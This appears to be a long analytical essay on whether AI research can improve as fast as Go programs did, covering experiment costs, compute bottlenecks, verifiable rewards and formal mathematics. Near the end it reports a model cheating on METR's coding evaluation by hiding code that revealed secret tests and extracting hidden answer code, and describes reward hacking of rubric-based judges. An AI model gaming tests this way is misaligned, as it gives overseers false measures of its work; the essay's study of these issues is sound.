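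An advance worth ten years of previous progress is large by the standards of other fields. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no single advance in chess worth more than that between 1984 and 2018. The most notable, in 2008, was worth four years. Even AlexNet was worth less than ten years in AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, though every other team up to 2012 had mislabelled at least a quarter of the images.

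It is harder to establish whether DeepMind's engineers saw a jump. The company built AlphaGo in successive versions. David Silver, who led the project, said at a May 2017 event that the version then playing Ke Jie had trained entirely on games its predecessors played against themselves, according to Okun, who reported from the event. This fits a series of improvements but doesn't show how large each one was. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* identifies the missing evidence as how many designs the team tried and how good the second-best was. If the rejected designs were nearly as strong as the chosen one, progress inside the company was gradual.

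Smooth progress inside a laboratory would still give everyone else little warning. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200, at the same growth rate, changes all of society.

### Self-driving cars as the slow case

Critics of the Go comparison often cite driving instead. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They write that self-driving cars improved through a loop much like AlphaZero's, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. The process took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero. They attribute the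 difference to safety, which limits how far a company can expand each round of driving beyond the last.

AlphaZero's few hours are one program's training time, while the two decades are how long an industry has worked on driving. Measured in years of development, driving has taken less time than programs took to go from beginner to champion at Go, chess or draughts. Narayanan and Kapoor also give no date at which a car first drove as well as a novice or an expert, so their figure is not a crossing time in AI Impacts' sense. Their explanation doesn't depend on the contrast, however. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without harming anyone, and a car can't learn from crashes that way.

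Safety explains only part of the delay. Waymo's simulated mileage shows that engineers had plenty of trials but lacked realistic ones. Driving also demands unusual reliability. In the debate with Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky said that a car that does well in 99% of road situations has almost no economic value unless someone builds new cities with fenced-off roads for such cars. He also blames governments, which can be slow to approve even a car that works. These causes overlap because regulators and customers demand reliability to prevent deaths. Neither Yudkowsky nor Narayanan and Kapoor estimate how many years each cause added.

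The safety limit applies only weakly to AI research, because most of it takes place on computers, where a failed experiment wastes time and money but injures nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety to constrain research that needs experiments on people, such as drug testing or economic policy. The demand for reliability also applies only weakly, because a laboratory can discard 99 bad ideas and keep the hundredth, provided it can tell which one is good.

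### Crossing times and the three conditions

Atari video games are another fast case. Brundage found that programs playing them were near human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. By March 2016, their average score across games was about six times the human average. The table compares all the cases against the three conditions that made Go convenient.

| Domain | Simulator | Exact scoring | Self-generated data | Stretch measured | Years |
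|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | yes | yes | yes | beginner to superhuman | about 49 |
| Draughts | yes | yes | yes | beginner to champion | about 38 |
| Go | yes | yes | yes | beginner to superhuman | over 30 |
| Go | yes | yes | yes | professional to superhuman | about 2 |
| StarCraft | yes | yes | yes | beginner to high professional | about 20 |
| Atari games | yes | yes | yes | around human level | about 2 |
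| *Jeopardy!* | no | yes | no | weaker champion to beyond the best | 2–3 |
| ImageNet | no | yes, against fixed labels | no | untrained to trained | 3 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | no | no, pooled expert opinion | no | just below expert to expert | 10–20 |
| Driving | imperfect | partly | partly | no dated endpoints | over 20 |

Machines took decades to cross the human range in chess and draughts, even though both games met all three conditions and Samuel used self-play early on, so the conditions are not enough for a fast crossing. A simulator isn't necessary either, since machines crossed quickly on ImageNet and *Jeopardy!* without one. Both had large collections of human-made examples and an answer key, which fits Hassabis's view that enough data can replace a simulator. Every fast case in the table had exact scoring, while retinopathy, where the score is an average of specialists' opinions,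 was slow. If that pattern holds, progress would be faster in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a set of tests can supply the score, than in research that people have to judge.

The table has too few rows to establish any of this. AI Impacts concedes that most of its cases, and the ones it knows best, are board games. The stretches it compares are unequal, and the methods changed over time. Deep Blue relied heavily on chess expertise from its engineers, and much of the 49 years chess took therefore reflects how fast people could improve programs by hand. Anyone who expects AI to learn research through training could fairly object that this is the wrong speed to extrapolate.

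Computing power also grew at very different rates. OpenAI calculated a 300,000-fold increase in the computing used for training between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. If processor power doubled every two years, as it did for much of the period before, the same increase would take about 36 years, nearly as long as the whole crossing in draughts. Most of the fast cases fall within those five years or just before.

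More computing power helped only when programs could use it. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little to improve Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, although chess programs could use them to look further ahead. Extra processors began to help Go programs after Monte Carlo tree search arrived. Programmers had always been able to simulate Go perfectly, but for decades they lacked both the computing power and the method to learn much from the simulations.

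## Cheap trials in games and in research

By the time DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, researchers had the method and computing power to make full use of a simulator. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run averaged about 19 finished games a second. At 0.4 seconds a move, a 200-move game took about 80 seconds, so roughly 1,500 games must have been in progress at any moment. A laboratory can also run experiments in parallel, so the comparison with research depends on the resources each experiment requires and how much researchers learn from it.

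### OpenAI Five

In April 2019 a program called OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the game is harder for a program than Go. Each team sees only part of the map. A game lasts about 45 minutes and takes around 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 in Go. Each decision is a choice among at least 8,000 actions, compared with about 250 in Go.

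OpenAI's Dota 2 program played about 45,000 years of games against itself over ten months (OpenAI, 2019). Restarts took up some of that time, and the program trained on about 180 days, averaging 250 years of play per day. At 45 minutes a game, that is roughly 500 million games, about a hundred times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its short run. An early version was already playing 180 years' worth of games a day on 128,000 processor cores and 256 graphics processors, according to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). OpenAI ran each game at about half normal speed so that it could fit slightly more than twice as many games on the same machines.

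The finished program won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against the public, losing 42 games to 29 teams. It played a reduced version of Dota, with 17 of the 117 characters. Even with a simulator, a harder game took far more practice and months of training.

The program also needed a constant supply of new games. In small tests, training on each piece of game data two or three times instead of once roughly halved the learning speed, and using it eight times could prevent the program from becoming competent. This training method could not make up for a shortage of games by reusing old ones, as a human player can by studying a few closely. OpenAI acknowledged that so much experience can be impractical to obtain outside a game or simulation.

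### A trial in AI research

The Dota project also shows how long a trial takes when researchers are testing how to build a program. To test a change, they write the code, train a model with it, and then work out whether the change affected the results. OpenAI's team made a major change to the program or its training about every two weeks. A clean test of each change would have required training again from scratch. The team retrained from scratch once, at the end, with the final design. It reports that this run took two months, although the dates it lists are less than four weeks apart. The team estimated that retraining after each of its twenty major changes would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40.

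Instead, the team transferred the partly trained network into each new design and continued training. This saved time but left the program weaker than it could have been. The version trained from scratch used about a fifth as much computing power as the one that had been through all the changes, and won over 98% of its games against it.

For narrower questions, the team ran experiments of about a week, at an eighth of the scale of the final retraining. Even these needed too much compute to run for every question. Berner and colleagues say that they settled many details, including some large ones, by historical accident or from preliminary tests. AlphaGo Zero could have finished about 11 million games in the week that one such experiment took.

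Trials in AI research vary widely in size. Wu's tests of KataGo took two days each, and Jang spent about $4,000 on all the experiments before his final run. Full training runs for frontier models, the most capable of their time, are far larger. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 of its 400,000 graphics processors, according to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. Using all of them, the company could have done at most 25 runs of that size at once.

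Most of a laboratory's research compute goes to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, including any training that did not directly produce a public model.

### How much one result teaches

Information theory gives a way to compare these trials. The less likely a result was, the more a learner finds out from it. If a trial succeeds with probability p, a success carries −log₂p bits of information and a failure carries −log₂(1−p). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average for a pass/fail result:

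H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p)

| Pass rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.152 | 0.469 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.0145 | 0.081 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.000014 | 0.00018 |

At a pass rate of 1%, a success is very informative, but 99 trials in 100 fail, and each failure provides little information because it was already likely. If each trial takes a week, the learner gets an average of 0.08 bits of information a week. AlphaGo Zero's games provided up to one bit each, or as many as 11 million bits a week, about 140 million times as much. That figure excludes the search, which added a corrected target for every move, or nearly 4,000 targets a second.

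Dwarkesh Patel applied this argument to training language models in a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast. A model's learning per unit of compute equals the number of trials that compute allows, multiplied by the bits learned from each trial. Other people had pointed out that reinforcement learning gets few trials for its compute. Patel added that each trial also provides very little information for most of training. He reasoned that raising the pass rate from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes about as much compute as raising it from there to one in 1,000, so a model spends most of its training at pass rates where each result provides little information. Learning is also erratic at low pass rates, because many batches of attempts contain no successes and then a rare success causes a large correction.

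Language models learn much faster from text than from reinforcement learning, because every token (a word or part of a word) shows the model what it should have predicted. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token for most of its training on text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that an attempt in reinforcement learning can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens before it receives a single score. Reinforcement learning works anyway, so a low bit count does not rule out useful learning.

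The formula for H(p) assumes that a trial reveals only whether it passed. Patel also discusses richer feedback, and research usually provides some. For instance, a training run measures the model's error. If that measurement can distinguish 100 equally likely levels of performance, it provides log₂100, or 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as a pass/fail result when the chance of passing is 1%. Error messages, logs and colleagues' written comments add more information. OpenAI Five also received partial scores during each game, for collecting resources and for characters' deaths, and its developers found these scores important.

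Prior knowledge helps by raising the pass rate. A researcher who can pick experiments with a 10% chance of success learns nearly six times as much from each result as one whose experiments succeed 1% of the time. People also learn from much more than the final outcome. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who has founded several companies. Very little of what she knows comes from the bare fact that the last one succeeded or failed.

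The ratio of 140 million therefore compares Go at its best with research at close to its worst. If richer feedback and better choices made each experiment a thousand times as informative, the ratio would still be about 140,000. But a researcher may need far fewer bits, since AlphaGo Zero had to learn everything from random play and a researcher often needs only to choose between two designs. The bit count shows why AI research can't copy AlphaGo Zero's way of learning at anything like the same speed, but it doesn't show how fast a more efficient learner could improve.

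Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports both sides of that question. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks AI systems will probably find ways to learn much more efficiently, because people already have them. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, a tiny fraction of what Waymo's cars needed. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that however efficiently AI systems learn, they can't learn from studies that nobody has run yet.

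### Small experiments and learned simulators

Researchers can use less compute per trial by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating to large ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, represent the saving with a factor x. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run, x is 1,000, and the compute for one full-sized experiment is enough for a thousand small ones. According to Josephson in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, much of the debate about rapid AI progress depends on whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

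Some algorithmic improvements appear to help more at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale but 2.5 a year at frontier scale. An experimenter with only small models would have seen less than the full benefit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale.

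Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A,T)·T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing without more compute. They also offer a less restrictive explanation of Gundlach's finding. Researchers may have found improvements that suit large models because they expected their models to keep growing, and might have found others if compute had stayed fixed.

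Another approach is to learn a simulator from data by training a network to predict what will follow from an action. Researchers call such a network a world model. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learned to predict the consequences of its moves without being given the rules. But it learned from games played under the real rules, so it still needed many trials that were easy to run. A simulator doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. OpenAI used only a hand-built simulation to train a robotic hand to turn a block, and the skill carried over to the physical hand.

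A learned simulator for AI research would have to predict a training run's outcome from a description of the run. The nearest thing researchers have is a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of past runs. The standard one, from 2022, predicts a language model's error from the amount of data and compute used to train it. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. A scaling law also describes designs researchers have already tried. A new idea is valuable partly because it changes the pattern the law describes, and past runs contain little evidence about how the pattern will change.

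### Many experiments at once

AI systems can also work in parallel. If a laboratory runs a hundred week-long experiments side by side, each with a 1% chance of success, it has a 63% chance of at least one success within the week. Running them one after another would take almost two years. The compute bill is the same either way, but the parallel approach requires having all the machines at once. Language models can already write and run experiments fairly well, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's introduction to the Jang interview, so AI agents reduce the labour of each experiment, but they don't shorten the training run.

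Parallel work also has diminishing returns when later steps depend on earlier ones. When Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five on batches eight times as large, and ran eight times as many games at once, it learned only about 2.5 times as fast early in training. The benefit seemed to grow as the program improved, so a one-week test would underestimate it. A research project faces a similar limit if its second round of experiments depends on the results of the first.

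Agents may get more from each experiment by thinking longer. *TasteVal* (2026) tested this with Anthropic's Opus 5.0, measuring success by a compute multiplier, which expresses the improvements a system finds as a saving in compute. The model ran at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, it had to generate at least 200,000 tokens during an experiment before it could sit idle, unless the experiment finished first. The multiplier rose with the amount of thinking across the four settings. This is direct evidence that more thinking can make up for some shortage of experiments, although it comes from one model on one set of tasks, and the model still had experiments to learn from.

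In Go, thinking is nearly the same as experimenting, because a program that looks ahead computes exactly what would happen on the board. An agent doing AI research can only predict an experiment's result by thinking about it, and that thinking uses compute that could have gone to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute spent running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

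### Compute as a limit on research

If AI systems made research labour almost unlimited, progress would depend on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and more labour can make up for a lack of compute. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one sets a limit. A standard formula for research output F from compute K and labour L is:

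F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The weight γ sets how much compute counts relative to labour. Suppose γ is 0.5 and K and L both start at 1, so output is also 1. If ρ is −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows and output approaches 0.5⁻⁵, or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives about the same figure, a 30-fold speed-up from an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. With ρ at −1, the ceiling would be only 2, so a modest change in the estimate of ρ greatly changes the possible speed-up.

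Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They compared changes in compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of compute. If companies shift strongly towards compute as it becomes cheaper, compute and labour are probably substitutes.

The answer depends on whether the compute input is measured as the raw quantity of compute or as the number of experiments a company can run at close to frontier size. Raw compute, the baseline measure, became much cheaper relative to labour, and companies used far more of it per employee. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because frontier models grew faster than the price of compute fell.

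| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Compute and labour are strong substitutes in the first version and close to perfect complements in the second, since σ can't be negative and −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks give qualitatively similar results, but in the last row the raw-compute estimate falls below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements.

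The second version also rests on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This means the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute implies a very different ratio, although the two sources may define training differently. Getting the ratio wrong would have little effect on the estimate of σ if the true ratio were constant, but would distort it if the true ratio changed over the years.

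Other objections concern the formula itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* points out that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, while research labour grew by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, we would expect much of the extra compute to have been wasted for lack of researchers. This is a reason to doubt very low values of σ, though useful experiments could also have grown larger and absorbed the compute.

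In newer work, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. By their rough calculation, each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability, must increase research productivity by at least about 15% for AI progress to keep accelerating without extra compute or people. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using AI after models had risen by about 16 points, which works out to about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to increase. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the same feedback from AI to AI research but leaves out compute for experiments, though it acknowledges that this compute could limit progress.

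Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data are too weak to decide the question and that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

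## Exact scoring in games, mathematics and research

A laboratory that could run unlimited experiments would still have to find out which ones had worked. In Go, the rules determine who won at the end of every game. Research has many ways of scoring results, from proof checkers to citations counted over decades. They differ in how soon they produce a score and how easily a high score can mislead.

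*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that help improve themselves, and ranks scorers by reliability. Programs that check formal proofs come first, because by design they accept only valid ones. Next come tests that run code, then models acting as judges, and last a model's confidence in its own answer. The table below divides the ranking more finely, puts game rules at the top and adds the human verdicts that research relies on. In the table, a rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer, and unit tests are short programs that check whether code gives the right output.

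| Scorer | Typical time to a verdict | How a high score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Game rules | under a second | hardly at all, once the rules are mechanical |
| Proof checker | seconds to minutes | the formal statement may differ from the intended one |
| Unit tests | seconds to minutes | code may pass and still fail on untested cases |
| Benchmark metric | minutes to weeks | a system may exploit flaws in the benchmark |
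| Model judge with a rubric | seconds | padding and flattery may raise the score |
| Peer judgement | hours to months | reviewers may disagree or share a blind spot |
| Later influence | years | citations may follow fashion |

The order is approximate, since a careful expert can be more reliable than a poor set of tests. Scorers lower in the table generally apply to more kinds of work. Chen and colleagues found that AI systems have improved themselves most where a scorer near the top was available, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. In an experiment they describe, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over those rounds. Adding a single outside check in the third round made it rise again.

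### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei predicts from this pattern that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His "verifier's law" also holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable.

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
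2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict closely follows the solution's true quality.
5. The check can rank solutions from better to worse.

Go has the first four properties. A single game gives only a win or a loss, but averaging over many games gives a ranking, and Wei allows such averaging for other pass/fail tasks. A week-long training run lacks the second property, however exact its final measurement is. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), proposed a similar test, under which an AI system can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and receive a reward for each.

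Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them. But he adds that a benchmark without these properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore has few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so we can't tell from it how much of the progress was due to easy verification. Chess and draughts had exact scoring, yet programs took decades to master them. The law is more plausible as a claim about which tasks current training methods can solve than about how long each task will take.

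Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or a thorough set of tests for a program. This is harder for other tasks. Someone can propose a new diet in a minute, but finding out whether it improves people's health takes years.

Some useful research already meets all five conditions. Google's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. The aim is one good answer to one open problem, so the system doesn't have to do well on problems it hasn't practised, as an ordinary machine learning system must. According to Chen and colleagues, AlphaEvolve also found faster ways to multiply matrices and better schedules for Google's data centres,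 so exact scoring has already helped to improve the infrastructure used to develop AI.

### Training on verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies exact scoring to language models. An automatic check computes the reward, or training score, for example by comparing an answer with a known one or running unit tests. Group relative policy optimisation is a common version of this method.

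1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, r, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training program turns each reward into an advantage, A, which measures how much better the attempt was than the rest of its group.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
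5. The cycle repeats with other problems.

The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the model makes four attempts and one is correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58.

| Correct attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
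|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | – | no signal |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.433 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 | no signal | – |

A rare success counts for more than a routine one. If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. With a pass rate of 1%, about 4% of groups of four attempts contain any success, whereas at 50%, nearly 88% contain both successes and failures. Training therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

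Two limits keep the model from changing too fast. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, give the standard formula, in which training tries to maximise the average over the group of:

min(ρ_i·A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i) − β·D

Here ρ_i is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function replaces any ρ_i outside the range from 1−ε to 1+ε with the nearest end of that range. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, making the attempt more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference version, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

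AlphaGo Zero's search gave the network a separate correction for each move, but this method gives every word of an attempt the same advantage. If two mistakes in a solution cancel out, both earn full credit. Researchers can reduce the problem by scoring each step, but then people have to label the steps or train another model to label them.

The reward in the formula could come from an exact checker, but it could equally be a grade from another model or an idea's share of wins against rival ideas. The training program would treat each of these the same way, so the method extends easily to research. However, the quality of what the model learns depends on the scorer.

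### Mathematics as the test case

Mathematics is the best test of exact scoring outside games, because a program can check an entire proof. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to find Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, much as AlphaZero learned to find good moves. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after people translated the problems into Lean.

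A July 2025 comment on the Lean community forum also compares this approach to AlphaZero's, and contrasts it with newer systems that teach a language model to write Lean directly. The model can then check each step as it goes, which gives it much more feedback than one verdict at the end. Formal proof also guards against language models' tendency to produce convincing but wrong mathematical arguments. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues report what they describe as the first large-scale evaluation of this approach on open problems.

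Progress on problems with checkable answers has been very fast. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5% on 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and it later solved the one problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The rise from about 5% to 97.6% took fourteen months, less time than Go programs took to get from professional level to beyond the world champion.

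The two scores come from different versions of the test, and neither measures performance against the human range. They also don't show how much of the gain came from verifiable rewards and how much from larger models or more computing power. Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. Even when a program can compare answers perfectly, people still have to write the problems and the answer key.

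AI systems have since produced new theorems as well as answers to set problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports new results that an internal version of Astra found on ten problems, in fields ranging from lattice cryptography to quantum complexity. People used the same model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean certificate for each argument. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, which Willison (2026) takes to mean $2,000 per problem. The pass rate on open problems is unknown because, as Willison pointed out, OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

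In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so the manuscripts can't all be counted as established theorems.

A proof that has not been formalized needs human readers to check it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an attempt at ten research-level problems set by leading mathematicians, and acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. These proofs therefore belong under peer judgement in the table of scorers, even though they are mathematics.

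### Correct theorems and important ones

A Lean certificate confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. The certificate also doesn't show whether the result is new or worth having.

The ten results from OpenAI show the difference. According to Scientific American, many experts became frustrated as they worked through the nearly 250-page paper. They said two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent mathematical literature without properly citing them. This contradicted OpenAI's original description of the problems as having seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The objection doesn't make either proof wrong, and Lean would accept a proof whether or not its main idea was new.

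The 722 manuscripts create a similar difficulty on a larger scale. A checker can sort the formal proofs into valid and invalid, but it can't identify which ten a mathematician should read first. That choice depends on what other mathematicians are trying to do and on what each result makes possible.

Scaling laws, which predict a model's error before training, became central to how laboratories plan training runs. Dwarkesh Patel argued in his interview with Jang on the Dwarkesh Podcast that in 2015 no automatic procedure could have told the scaling-laws paper apart from one with just another random plot. Even a perfect check of the plot's accuracy would not have helped, because the finding's value lay in what laboratories later did with it.

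Smaller decisions in AI research are hard to score too. If an experiment fails, the idea may be wrong or the code may have a bug. Patel recalled Ilya Sutskever saying that he was a good researcher partly because he had strong beliefs about which ideas ought to work, so he knew when to keep looking for a bug. Improvements that work separately may also fail when combined, and Patel had heard rumours of training runs at AI laboratories that went wrong for this reason. Jang added that an improvement's value can fade, and he suspected that some of the methods that sped up KataGo's training matter much less on current chips.

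Jang proposed Go as a partial remedy. An AI researcher could try to build a better Go program, with games against KataGo as the final test. It could also predict a modified program's strength or scaling curve, and a training run would test the prediction. This would give an exact score to one part of research taste, the ability to foresee which changes will help. Jang expected the skill to transfer to harder fields, and gave the example of DeepMind's staff, who had moved from games to language models. Patel replied that people had once blamed Google's slow start in language models on its attachment to older methods. Both argued from people's careers, which are weak evidence about how a trained model would generalise.

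### Cheating on software tests

Software tests are appealing as a source of verifiable rewards because they run quickly and give a definite result, but a program can pass a test without doing the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. The evaluation used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

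METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In some intermediate submissions, Sol hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's ability depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

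| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Counting the tasks as failures understates Sol's ability if it could have solved some of them honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed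 none of its conclusions as a result.

METR was measuring Sol, not training it, so the cheating only spoiled a measurement. If the same flawed tests had supplied the reward in training, each undetected cheat would have been rewarded and become more likely. AlphaGo Zero had no such opportunity to cheat in Go, but research code runs on ordinary computers where a system can reach files, logs and test scripts. A system that gets better at programming may also get better at finding ways around the tests.

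### Grading with rubrics

Where no test exists, a language model can grade the work against a rubric, which replaces a vague question about quality with several narrower yes-or-no questions. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine judges on 150 examples chosen to mislead them with length, formatting or tone. Without rubrics, the judges averaged between 36% and 54%, when guessing would give about 50%. With rubrics, the averages rose to between 64% and 84%.

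A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is a poor predictor of how accurately it will grade a model trained against it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with rewards from either a weak or a strong judge. They compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three leading models that had no part in the training. Their exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by importance, that all three outside judges rejected.

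| Judge used in training | Agreement with outside judges before training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 76–83% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

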